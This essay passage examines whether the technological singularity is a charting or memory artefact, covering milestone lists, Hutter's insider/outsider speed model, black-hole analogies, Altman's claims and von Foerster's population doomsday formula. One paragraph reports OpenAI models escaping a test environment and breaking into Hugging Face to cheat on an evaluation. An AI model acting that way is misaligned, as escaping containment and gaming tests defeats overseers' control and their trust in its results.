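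But this doesn't follow from the geometry alone. Suppose the true milestones fell in about 520 BC, AD 760, 1400, 1720, 1880, 1960 and 2000, with gaps that halve each time. Someone in 1800 would know only the first four. The milestone of 1400 would be 400 years old with a gap of 320 years after it, which is 80% of its age instead of half. The milestone of 1720 would be 80 years old and have no successor yet. These points bend away from the straight line. A careful observer would notice that the gaps had been halving, add the remaining ones (160, 80, 40 and so on, which total 320 years) to 1720, and get 2040 instead of 1800.

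Kelly's claim about Franklin therefore holds only if Franklin would have chosen different milestones, including recent ones that later historians left out.

### How memory can produce a straight line

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that people do this. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he first built his own case for convergence. He took a human lifetime of 80 years as his unit and 2040 as the end point, and found a major development at each halving of the remaining time. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, the bow and arrow came at 256, agriculture at 128 and writing at 64. The list continues to the personal computer and the Web at half a lifetime. He claimed each date was right to within about 10%.

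Schmidhuber then gave reasons to distrust the list. He was born in 1963 and wanted to see the convergence, so he might have picked the patterns that suited him. He also proposed a general rule of memory, for individuals and for history books alike. People may give equal space to periods that double in length as they go further back, so that the time between four and eight lifetimes ago gets about as much room as the time between two and four. They remember or record only a few events from each period. Important events would then seem to come faster and faster towards the observer's own time, whenever that was.

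The effect could make a steady history look like an accelerating one. Suppose something important has happened every four years for the past 1,024 years. A historian who follows the rule keeps one event from each period and lists events from 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 years ago.

| Listed event | Gap to the next listed event | Important events during the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 years ago | 512 years | 128 |
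| 512 years ago | 256 years | 64 |
| 256 years ago | 128 years | 32 |

Each time the age halves, the gap between events halves too, so the points fall on a straight line on logarithmic axes. A complete record would give a horizontal line at four years. If the true pace had doubled every century, or had slowed down, the historian would still draw the same sloping line, because the rule for choosing events fixes the dates in advance. A straight line on such a chart is therefore evidence of acceleration only if the list-maker chose the events in some other way.

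Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 who looked back on Western book printing (about 1444), the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation about 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first, and if the gaps kept halving, the dates would converge on 1540. He also pointed out that the people who compiled Kurzweil's milestone lists were all contemporaries and might share one bias.

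The hypothesis is plausible, but Schmidhuber offered it as a question, and his historian is invented. Real lists of great events written in the sixteenth century would be a good test. Memory would be the better explanation if they converged on their own century, while the acceleration would look real if they converged on the twenty-first. Memory also explains less about the older part of Kurzweil's list, which comes from fossils and rocks, although people still decide which fossils matter.

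In a companion paper, *2006*, Schmidhuber (2007) extended his own list into the future. He expected many computers to have more raw computing power than a human brain in about 2020, and asked whether self-improving machines would start a runaway process in about 2030. Now that 2020 has passed, a list-maker who wants to keep the pattern can enter the arrival of large language models, but another could enter the pandemic, which shows how much freedom list-makers have.

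### Modis on the milestone data

Kurzweil expected people to distrust his choice of events, so he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. He also reproduced a chart of 28 "canonical milestones", which Modis had made by grouping similar events from different lists.

Modis, who had collected the data, thought them much weaker than Kurzweil implied. He said two of his fourteen original lists were not independent. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had supplied one without dates, so Modis added them, and the second consisted of Modis's own guesses. In both cases the other twelve lists heavily influenced him. Another list came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the internet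 with its own dates. Kurzweil then reached fifteen by adding a list that averaged thirteen of the others.

These faults are serious because the fifteen lists had to be independent to show that the trend might not depend on one person's taste. An average of existing lists adds no information, and someone who fills in dates with twelve other lists in mind will tend to reproduce their pattern. Schmidhuber's objection would apply even if the modern authors were perfectly independent of one another.

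Modis (2012) also tested the trend as a forecast in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He calculated that if the trend continued, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century, and he considered such events already overdue. His canonical list has only about three entries for that century: modern physics; a cluster that includes DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy; and the internet. Even so, it is hard to name four events of 2025 that belong beside them. People usually overrate recent events, which makes this stronger evidence against the trend.

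Modis's own alternative has done no better. He holds that all natural growth follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and that an exponential trend can increase at most about 14-fold after it begins to seriously affect society. He put the ceiling for internet use at 72% of people in the United States, and at 33% outside the United States and the European Union for the following decade. He allowed for a new wave of growth after a lull of about ten years, but internet use went well past both figures without the lull. His method is also weak because it estimates the ceiling from the position of the knee, which he had shown to depend on the observer.

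### Kurzweil's reply

In his May 2006 reply to Kelly, Kurzweil called Drum's extension of the chart "utterly invalid". He argued that a forecaster may extend a straight line only if time is on a linear axis and the quantity is on a logarithmic one, and only after checking that the underlying technologies can keep improving. He wrote that the Countdown chart was meant only to show that major changes had come faster and faster in the past. For forecasting, he preferred a chart that has a linear time axis and shows how quickly people adopted inventions from the telephone to the mobile phone.

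Kurzweil is right about the extension, because the line reaches zero wherever the chart-maker places the present. But his defence means that the chart, called "Countdown to Singularity", can no longer be used to predict one. It also doesn't address the memory problem. A historian could draw the same line for a history without acceleration, which matters a great deal if the chart's only purpose is to establish past acceleration.

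These criticisms don't affect his date for the Singularity, 2045, because it doesn't depend on the milestone lists. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument for the date as an extrapolation of computer hardware, combined with a guess about how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society. One step is that $1,000 will buy about 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s. A critic of the date has to dispute the hardware trend or the guess.

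Kurzweil also argued that smooth growth can still transform the world, though he accepted that an exponential looks the same everywhere. His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, which grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and then 80,000 in successive years. Only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, again in three doublings. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second had far greater consequences.

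This is a strong reply to Kelly. The rescaling argument considers only ratios along the curve, but the world contains fixed quantities to compare it with, such as the number of people on Earth or the computing power of a brain. An exponential passes each of them on a definite date, whatever the scale of the chart. In his book, Kurzweil tells of a lake owner who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of the water. Seven doublings later they cover all of it and his fish are dead. Although the pads grew at a constant rate throughout, they filled the lake on a definite date because its size was fixed.

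Modis objected that the knee is then just a level that most observers consider high, which invites bias. This objection is fair when the level is described only as "explosive" or "dramatic", but weaker when it is measurable, such as the point at which AI systems do more of a laboratory's research than its staff do. Whether passing that point changes the pace of progress depends on the feedback between AI and research, which charts of earlier growth cannot show.

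Kurzweil agreed with Kelly that the Singularity is "not a discrete event". Both men accept that the curve is smooth and that no date on it is mathematically special, but they still disagree about whether the levels ahead would make the coming decades different in kind.

### A pole that stays where it is

Kelly's argument relies on a constant doubling time, which only exponentials have. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, so charts that end at different dates no longer match. Winston's logarithmic chart would also look different, because a hyperbola still curves upwards on a logarithmic scale.

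The earlier hyperbola, x = 50/(50 − t), has its pole in year 50. The quantity is 1 in year 0, having doubled over the previous 50 years, and 5 in year 40, having doubled over the previous 10. In each case, the latest doubling took as long as the time left until the pole, so observers can use its length to predict the date. The table shows what happens when they apply the same rule to an exponential that doubles every 35 years.

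| Year of the forecast | Pole predicted from the hyperbola | Pole predicted from the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 50 | year 35 |
| 25 | year 50 | year 60 |
| 40 | year 50 | year 75 |
| 45 | year 50 | year 80 |

If growth is exponential, the Singularity is always 35 years away, which is the mirage Kelly describes. Hyperbolic growth itself determines the date, so every observer gets the same one.

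The artefact view therefore depends on a further claim, that nothing important grows hyperbolically. Felten wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment under the post that population and almost every measure of human output had done so over the long run. If he is right, this step of Felten's argument fails, at least as a general rule.

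The Countdown chart is also hyperbolic. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a curve to Modis's canonical milestones and found that the number of milestones per year is close to 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year. The formula fits almost perfectly and goes to infinity in 2029, but Korotayev expects progress to begin slowing around then.

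Kurzweil and Modis both call this pattern exponential, and it is in the sense that the gap between milestones shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time. But because the milestones come faster and faster, the growth is hyperbolic in calendar time. It could not have been exponential for long. If the rate of major change had always doubled every ten years, it would have been about 10^30 times lower a thousand years ago, too low for anyone to have invented agriculture by then.

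Korotayev's fitted pole in 2029 does not answer Kelly's objection to the Countdown chart, because Schmidhuber's rule produces almost the same formula. In the example of the forgetful historian, each gap is half the age of the event, so the rate is 2 divided by the number of years before the present. That is a hyperbola with nearly the same numerator as Korotayev's, and its pole is the day on which the historian writes. Korotayev's pole is only 34 years after the last milestone on Modis's list, the internet, dated to 1995, and that is a very short time on a list that goes back about ten billion years.

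If the acceleration is real, lists compiled in 1500, 1800 and 2000 should all point to roughly the same date, whereas if it comes from memory, later lists should point to later dates. Modern lists alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, however many there are. Korotayev also analysed a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently of Kurzweil, and found a pole in 2027. The agreement is impressive, but Panov was writing at almost the same time as Modis and Kurzweil, so we would also expect it if the acceleration came from memory.

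Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on what happens when AI does the research, not on milestone lists or people's memory of events like the Reformation. In the feedback model, if returns to research are above 1, doubling times shorten, and anyone could measure this as it happened.

When Kelly reposted the essay in 2026, a reader objected that its argument works for smooth exponentials but not for phase transitions, in which a gradual change suddenly brings new rules, as when cooling water freezes. In what is evidently his reply, Kelly agreed, admitted he had mixed up the two ideas, and wrote that a phase transition could come "any day now".

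## The case that it depends on where the observer stands

Kelly accepts that computers are changing the world and doubts only that people would notice a singular moment in that change. This is close to the standpoint view, which holds that the change is real but whether it looks singular depends on the observer. Similarly, the siren of a passing ambulance drops in pitch for someone on the pavement but not for the driver, though the siren is real and both hear it correctly.

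### Visible only in retrospect

Kelly argued in an essay in The Technium that nobody inside a shift to a new level of organisation can see it. He compared people to neurons. A neuron could not imagine a mind, yet adding more neurons to a few is all it takes to produce an alert mind, and no step would feel like a break.

Kelly's main historical example is language. He retells a friend's story in which someone at a campfire 100,000 years ago suddenly announces that the group is talking, with words. Kelly argues that this could never have happened, because people acquired speech too smoothly to notice. He expects the coming shift to be similar, with life seeming ordinary for the next hundred years until people slowly realise that something new has been there for a while.

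The example is weaker than it looks. Language probably took many generations to develop, so nobody could remember both the time before it and the time after. If AI transformed research within ten years, millions of people would remember what research was like before and after the change. The people round the campfire also had no concept of language before they had it, whereas people have been discussing the Singularity since the 1950s.

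Kelly's claim is also hard to test, because we would expect a decade to feel ordinary whether or not a hidden shift was under way. But he does establish that the normal feel of daily life is poor evidence that nothing unusual is happening.

### Insiders and outsiders

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter made the standpoint view more precise in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He separated an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which minds run faster and faster without necessarily becoming cleverer. Suppose a society of minds lives in a simulated world, and both run on the same computers. If the computers speed up, the minds, their clocks and their surroundings all speed up together, so these insiders notice no change in the pace of their lives. Outsiders, who still think at the speed of biological brains, see the simulated society do more and more each year.

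A simple model shows how much the two views can differ. Suppose the insiders start at human speed, and their research makes them 2% faster for every year they live through. Their speed x grows exponentially by their own calendar, at 2% a year forever. But when x is 10, they live through ten years for each year outside, so outsiders see growth of 20% a year. The growth rate outside is therefore 0.02x, which gives dx/dt = 0.02x². This is the hyperbolic equation from earlier, with its pole in year 50 of the outside calendar.

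| Outside year | Insiders' speed | Insider years so far | Growth per outside year | Growth per insider year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 25 | 2 | 35 | 4% | 2% |
| 45 | 10 | 115 | 20% | 2% |
| 49 | 50 | 196 | 100% | 2% |
| 49.9 | 500 | 311 | 1,000% | 2% |
| 50 | pole | no limit | no limit | 2% |

Both groups describe the same events correctly. Outsiders see a singularity on a definite date, while insiders see steady growth with no end. Physical limits would stop the process before year 50, but by then the two groups could have had very different experiences. At 500 times human speed, an hour-long meeting between insiders lasts about seven seconds for outsiders. An insider who asks a human a question and gets an answer ten seconds later by the human's clock has waited about 83 minutes.

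That last example also shows why real insiders would probably notice the acceleration. Only a society that needed nothing from outside could fail to notice it. When insiders looked out, the rest of the world would seem to be slowing down. If they were running 50 times faster than the outside world and needed a chip factory that took two outside years to build, they would experience the wait as a century.

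In his 1993 essay, reprinted as *What is the Singularity?*, Vinge wrote from the outsider's position when he forecast a rapid succession of ever more intelligent machines. Human readers are outsiders too, unless someone finds a way to speed up their brains.

### What the black-hole comparison gets right

Writers on the Singularity often borrow from the physics of black holes, but they tend to mix up three different things.

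Einstein's theory of gravity predicts a curvature singularity at the centre of a black hole. Tidal force, the difference in gravity between a traveller's head and feet, becomes infinite there, and the theory stops working. The event horizon, further out, is the boundary from within which not even light can escape. In the simplest case its radius is r_s = 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the black hole's mass and c is the speed of light. The radius is about 3 kilometres for a black hole with the mass of the Sun, and about 12 million kilometres for the one at the centre of our galaxy, which is about four million times as heavy.

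The third thing is a coordinate singularity, a term Ord borrowed for infinities that come from how something is measured. The usual formula for a black hole contains the term 1/(1 − r_s/r), which becomes infinite at the horizon, where r, the distance from the centre, equals r_s. Relabelling the axes removes this infinity, for example by measuring time with the clocks of falling travellers, though many physicists took it to be physical for decades. Similarly, longitude has no definite value at the North Pole, although the ice there is ordinary. Tidal force is proportional to M/r³, where M is the black hole's mass, so it is finite at the horizon and infinite only at the centre, and no relabelling removes that infinity.

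A traveller can therefore fall through the horizon of a large black hole without noticing. At the horizon of the one at the centre of our galaxy, the tidal force between head and feet is about a ten-thousandth of ordinary gravity on Earth. The blog post *The event horizon is near* suggests that Kurzweil's Singularity is better described as an event horizon, but adds that a black hole tears apart anyone who comes near its horizon, which is true only of small black holes. After crossing the horizon of one as large as our galaxy's, the traveller has up to about a minute before reaching its centre. A distant observer never sees the crossing, because the traveller seems to slow down, redden and fade just outside the horizon.

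The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this to AI in remarks reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. He said a person who crosses the horizon is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, yet "everything still seems the same as before". This illustrates the standpoint view better than Kelly's campfire, because the crossing is quick and the traveller cannot feel it despite knowing all about horizons. It also shows that an event can be unnoticeable without being subjective, since all observers who know the whole history agree on whether the traveller got in and whether any signal got out.

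### What Vinge, Kurzweil and Kelly each need from it

Vinge's main claim is that people will have to discard their old models. The closest match in physics is the curvature singularity, where general relativity fails. His "opaque wall" sounds more like an event horizon, but a horizon blocks signals and leaves the theory intact. Physicists can calculate what happens to a traveller inside, at least until shortly before the end, although they could never receive a report. A superhuman AI, by contrast, could send us any number of reports, and we might still be unable to predict what it would do next.

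In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil chose the event horizon, arguing that densities there are large but not infinite. His physics is slightly wrong, because the space at a horizon can be completely empty, and the largest black holes have a lower average density than air. But he is right that a horizon involves no infinity and that people can reason about what lies beyond it, as his own forecasts require. If such reasoning works well, though, the horizon adds little to his argument except a warning that the change will be profound.

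In The Technium, Kelly used the word "singularity" for the threshold beyond which no information escapes, which is actually the horizon. His argument about charts requires only a coordinate singularity, because the vertical part of an exponential disappears on a logarithmic axis. His argument that the shift will be visible only in retrospect requires a horizon that travellers cross without noticing, but even this is a poor match. Kelly thinks people will recognise the shift once they are past it, whereas a traveller who has crossed the horizon of a large black hole still finds nothing that marks it.

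In his 2026 comment, Kelly compared the original idea of a singularity to a phase transition "like a black hole horizon". But phase transitions and horizons are close to opposites, because water changes when it freezes, as anyone can check by touching it, while nothing changes locally at a horizon. If AI brings a phase transition, people should be able to find it by looking at how laboratories, companies or governments work, without waiting for hindsight.

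The observers' roles are also the reverse of those at a black hole. There, a traveller crosses the horizon in a finite time on her own watch, while a distant observer never sees her cross. In Hutter's speed explosion, the outsiders reach the pole in a finite time and the insiders never do. Relabelling the time axis turns the outsiders' hyperbola into a gentle exponential, but it does not get rid of year 50, which only lacks a date on the insiders' calendar. An outsider can still live to year 51 and look back on what happened.

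### Altman's singularity

The most prominent recent statement of the standpoint view is *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had begun. He thought superintelligence was close, but that life so far was much less strange than it should be.

Altman argues that the singularity feels gradual because people quickly get used to each advance. Soon after being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, they start asking when it will write a beautiful novel. He asked readers to compare how a forecast of near-human AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years actually felt. "From a relativistic perspective," he wrote, the singularity happens "bit by bit". He described progress as one smooth curve that always looks "vertical looking forward and flat going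 backwards".

This is true of any exponential at any date, as Winston's charts showed, so the smooth curve doesn't support Altman's other claim, that 2025 was already past a particular threshold. He offers a separate argument for that claim when he describes AI's help with AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

Altman's optimism about how the singularity will feel is also incomplete. In Hutter's model, only those who speed up with the change experience it as steady, and most people would not speed up. Altman considers that a decade of research might be done in a month. At that pace, someone who took a two-week holiday would come back to find more than four years of progress. People may get used to having such machines and still be unable to keep up with them.

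In July 2026 Altman went further, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk also wrote that we were in the Singularity. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, disagreed. He said a real singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

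Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney made a more technical case in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They wrote that a language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. To make it smarter, people would have to start another training run. They also rejected the idea that machines are overtaking humans on a single scale of intelligence, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

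Fixed settings don't rule out recursive self-improvement. A model that never changes can still help build its successor, just as human researchers make progress across generations without altering their brains. The point that people still start and direct the process is much stronger, although this could change. And if abilities don't fall on a single scale, there is no single date on which AI passes us. A translator and a plumber could reasonably give very different dates, which tends to support the view that the answer depends on where the observer stands.

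In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. He considered several definitions and thought none had been met, since people can still switch the systems off, have not merged with computers, and can still see some way into the future. He also took Good's ultraintelligent machine as a standard and listed ten things that even a lesser machine, one as good as the best humans, should be able to do. By his count, current AI could do at most two. He doubted that future generations would pick out one "magic moment".

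In December 2026, Altman changed his description again, saying on another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Within eighteen months, he had placed us past the event horizon, then in the singularity, and then just before it. One could reconcile these statements by giving the word a different meaning each time, but this would confirm Marcus's complaint. In the same interview, Altman said recursive self-improvement would need limits on how fast and how far it could go. That doesn't fit well with having passed an event horizon, since nobody who has crossed one can stop or turn back.

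### Is the stock market a singularity?

The computer scientist Nick Szabo criticized the most popular claim of the standpoint view, that the Singularity is the point past which we can't predict the future. By that definition, he argued, the stock market is an "ongoing, rolling singularity", and so is much of the weather. Futurists have always been bad at predicting the future, so he asked what would be new about an unpredictable one. In the discussion below his post, he gave earlier examples, such as the spread of literacy. Hardly anyone in the 1440s could have imagined a society in which most people could read. He saw these as complex changes that developed over time, and found no reason to call any of them a singularity.

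Szabo is right that unpredictability alone is far too weak a test. A reader of his post replied that markets and weather are predictable in many ways. Share prices tend to rise over the long run, and large swings are more common than a bell curve would suggest. Climate scientists disagree about future warming by only a few degrees. Vinge's worry is much broader, because it includes whether there will be any humans after the Singularity. In this narrower sense, a singularity would have to make even the broad features of the world unpredictable, to the best-informed forecasters as well as to the public.

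Another reader suggested that the future now becomes baffling sooner than it used to. He thought someone taken from 1600 to 1650 would be less surprised than someone taken from 1960 to 2010. That is only an impression, but people could measure how far ahead careful forecasters can make useful predictions. If that span has fallen from thirty years to five, something has changed in the world or in the forecasters, even though each forecaster has a different prediction horizon.

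### A horizon that recedes

A horizon may also be the wrong thing to look for, because some horizons retreat as people approach them. To someone standing on a beach, the sea's horizon is about 5 kilometres away, and it will still be that far away after she sails 5 kilometres towards it. Unlike the sea's horizon, a black hole's event horizon has a definite location. *The event horizon is near* blurs this difference when it describes the horizon as always appearing further down to someone falling in. The darkness seems to stay ahead of her, but she still crosses the actual horizon.

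A prediction horizon could move with the observer or stay at a fixed date. Suppose forecasters can always predict ten years ahead. Their horizon is 2036 in 2026 and 2046 in 2036, so they never reach it. But suppose they can predict ten years ahead in 2026, five in 2031 and only two in 2034. The horizon then stays at 2036, which suggests that something in the world is limiting their predictions. To tell the two cases apart, forecasters would have to measure how far ahead they can predict and repeat the measurement over several years, because a sense at any one time that the future is unpredictable, however widely shared, fits both cases.

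Some facts don't depend on the observer. If an AI system first completes one kind of task on 1 March and a harder kind on 1 June, the two events are 92 days apart for both Altman and Marcus. Insiders running a hundred times faster than people would live through about 25 years in that interval, but they could convert their calendar to ours and get the same 92 days. Observers can agree on the dates but may still disagree about which tasks matter, and the growth rate they calculate will depend on the scale they choose.

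Whether humans still do the research is another such fact. A laboratory could in principle send its human researchers home for three months and measure how much progress its AI systems made without them. If the work stopped, people would still be essential, however fast progress had felt. If it continued at the same pace, Good's loop would be running without them, even if the three months felt fairly ordinary to everyone involved.

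## Does long-run history point to a date?

World population is a better place to look for acceleration in history than lists of great events, because the number of people alive in a given year doesn't depend on what people choose to remember. The most famous forecast of a pole, the finite date at which a formula reaches infinity, was also based on world population.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

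In November 1960, the journal *Science* published a paper with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The power is almost exactly 1, so the curve is close to the simplest kind of hyperbola, and each doubling takes about half the time left before the pole. The formula typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%.

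Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who said 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the exact day was a joke. Von Foerster's paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. On 13 November 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
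|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The formula predicted population well for three decades. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), thinks population began to fall behind at about that time.

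Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the growth rate had peaked much earlier, in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. Population grew by about 2% a year in that decade, while the formula required only 1.5% to 1.7%, so population moved ahead of the forecast. In the 1980s it grew by 1.8% a year, while the formula required more than 2.1%, and the gap began to shrink. The forecast therefore looked accurate for about twenty years after the growth rate stopped rising as the formula required.

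The formula would have failed even if nobody had wanted a smaller family. By the start of 2025, it required population growth of more than 50% a year, which would be impossible even if every woman of childbearing age had a baby every year.

Von Foerster knew this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, discussed the paper with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek argument that people should limit population growth before the planet's limits forced them to. The paper proposed a control mechanism, a sort of thermostat for population, and estimated that keeping the population constant would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The global birth rate has since fallen to roughly that level, though no central mechanism brought it down. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.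 The formula does leave this out, but the paper ended by recommending that people have fewer children.

### How more people could mean faster growth

Von Foerster's team suggested that people who communicate can join forces against nature, so population growth speeds up as their numbers rise. They had no economic model of how this would work, but Kremer (1993) later supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

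Suppose total output is A × p^(2/3), where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent is below 1 because land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A/p^(1/3). Kremer assumed, as the economist Thomas Malthus had, that population grows when people have more than they need to get by and stops growing when they have just enough. If A doubles, p^(1/3) must also double to return output per person to that level, so population must grow eightfold. Population is therefore proportional to A³, and its percentage growth rate is three times that of technology.

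Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Inventing an idea takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million. A world with twice as many people therefore gets twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. If technology grows at g × p, where g is the inventiveness of one person, population grows at 3g × p. This gives dp/dt = 3gp², the equation for hyperbolic growth.

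Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BC. Across 37 periods, each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires. If growth followed that line from the 1960 population of 3.02 billion, population would become infinite in 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

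A correlation like this can't show that population caused the ideas, because something else might have raised both. Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated several regions until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have ended up with the best technology and the densest populations.

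| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmanians had neither, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the five regions had a 1 in 120 chance of falling into this order at random.

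This is better evidence for the mechanism than another well-fitting curve would be, but it is only five cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. The model reproduces the density of Europe, Asia and Africa only if people are about six times as inventive as the 37-period fit implies. Even then, it gives the Americas only about a sixth of their estimated density. The comparison therefore supports the claim that more people produce more ideas, but not any particular estimate of how many more.

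### Why the acceleration ended

Kremer's fuller model drops the simple model's assumption that population adjusts at once to any improvement in technology. There is a limit to how fast people can have children, but ideas arrive faster as the population grows. Eventually technology improves faster than the population can grow, and income per person begins to rise. In poor societies, higher incomes have usually meant more surviving children, but in rich ones they have gone with fewer, partly because parents give up more income for each hour spent raising children when wages are high.

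Prosperity therefore ends the acceleration, without famine or collapse. This fits what happened after 1960, but Kremer was writing three decades later and knew that growth had slowed, so the fuller model did not predict the slowdown.

For most of history, better technology produced more food, more food supported more people, and some of those people had ideas that improved technology again. This loop broke once families stopped having more children as their incomes rose. The gains went instead into higher living standards and machines like the tractor, which can replace dozens of farm workers but can't invent better technology.

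World output also stopped accelerating around this time and has since grown by a few per cent a year. The timing suggests that population had been driving both trends, but doesn't prove it, because the fast growth after the Second World War also came from rebuilding and from poorer countries catching up.

### A date that moved

If the hyperbola is real, people forecasting at different times should get the same pole. Von Foerster's team claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This assumes they had good estimates of world population, which none of them did.

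A simple way to check the claim is to calculate the pole from two population figures. Any two points determine a hyperbola of the form C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is the pole. If population was N₁ in year t₁ and N₂ in year t₂, then T = (N₂t₂ − N₁t₁)/(N₂ − N₁). The table uses Kremer's population figures up to 1990, and 7.8 billion for 2020.

| Year of the forecast | Earlier year used | Pole |
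|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 1000 BC | AD 418 |
| 1000 | AD 1 | 2788 |
| 1500 | 1000 | 2328 |
| 1800 | 1500 | 2068 |
| 1900 | 1800 | 2024 |
| 1960 | 1900 | 2030 |
| 1990 | 1960 | 2029 |
| 2020 | 1990 | 2085 |

Forecasters in 1900, 1960 and 1990 would have got almost the same date. Exponential growth could not produce this agreement, so Kelly's mirage doesn't explain the population record of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. But a Roman using this method would have put the date in the fifth century, and someone in the year 1000 would have put it in the twenty-eighth. Since 1990, the predicted date has been moving away again.

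Later researchers used more data and more elaborate methods. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, studied population and world output over two thousand years, along with stock market indices, one going back to 1790. Simple fitted curves reached infinity in 2078 for population, and in 2067 and 2068 for two American stock indices. They considered these dates unreliable because the data were noisy and quite different curves fitted almost equally well. They then added oscillations that speed up as the curve nears infinity, and settled on 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy.

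The added oscillations make the date less convincing, since a more flexible formula will almost always fit better. Johansen and Sornette read the pole as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, not as a forecast of infinite population. They suggested that the change had already begun, because population growth peaked in about 1970, some eighty years before their pole. They point out that eighty years is only about 4% of the period they studied, but a theory that allows the turning point to come eighty years early is very hard to refute.

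In 2020, David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a model of world output that includes random shocks, so that a plague or a boom can push the economy off its path and change what follows. The model gives a range of dates instead of a single one. Using estimates of output since 10,000 BC, Roodman found a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite. He took this infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, and noted that recent growth had been slower than expected under the model.

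Korotayev's fits to two lists of great events give earlier dates, 2029 for Modis's list and 2027 for Panov's. Modis and Panov had no sources in common. Modis used only works published in English, Panov used mostly Russian ones, and the origin of life is the only event to which they gave the same name and date. Korotayev was also struck by how closely both formulas resemble von Foerster's, but the resemblance is less impressive because selective memory alone can produce such a formula.

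Korotayev interprets the pole as a turning point, after which global change will slow for a long time. The fit alone can't justify this, because it can't show whether a curve is about to level off. His interpretation is more plausible for population, whose growth has already slowed, than for technology, where a different process might take over.

### One smooth curve or a few jumps?

Every fit that reaches back before about 1800 depends on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. For the last twelve thousand years, Kremer relied mainly on an atlas by the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Their estimates from 200 BC onwards draw on historical records such as Roman and Chinese censuses, and the earlier ones on archaeology. Kremer argues that random errors would tend to hide the relationship between population and growth, so they can't explain why he found it. He was more worried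 that the estimates reflected a theory their makers already held. But McEvedy and Jones seem to have pictured population rising after a major invention and then levelling off, which would have biased their estimates away from a smooth hyperbola.

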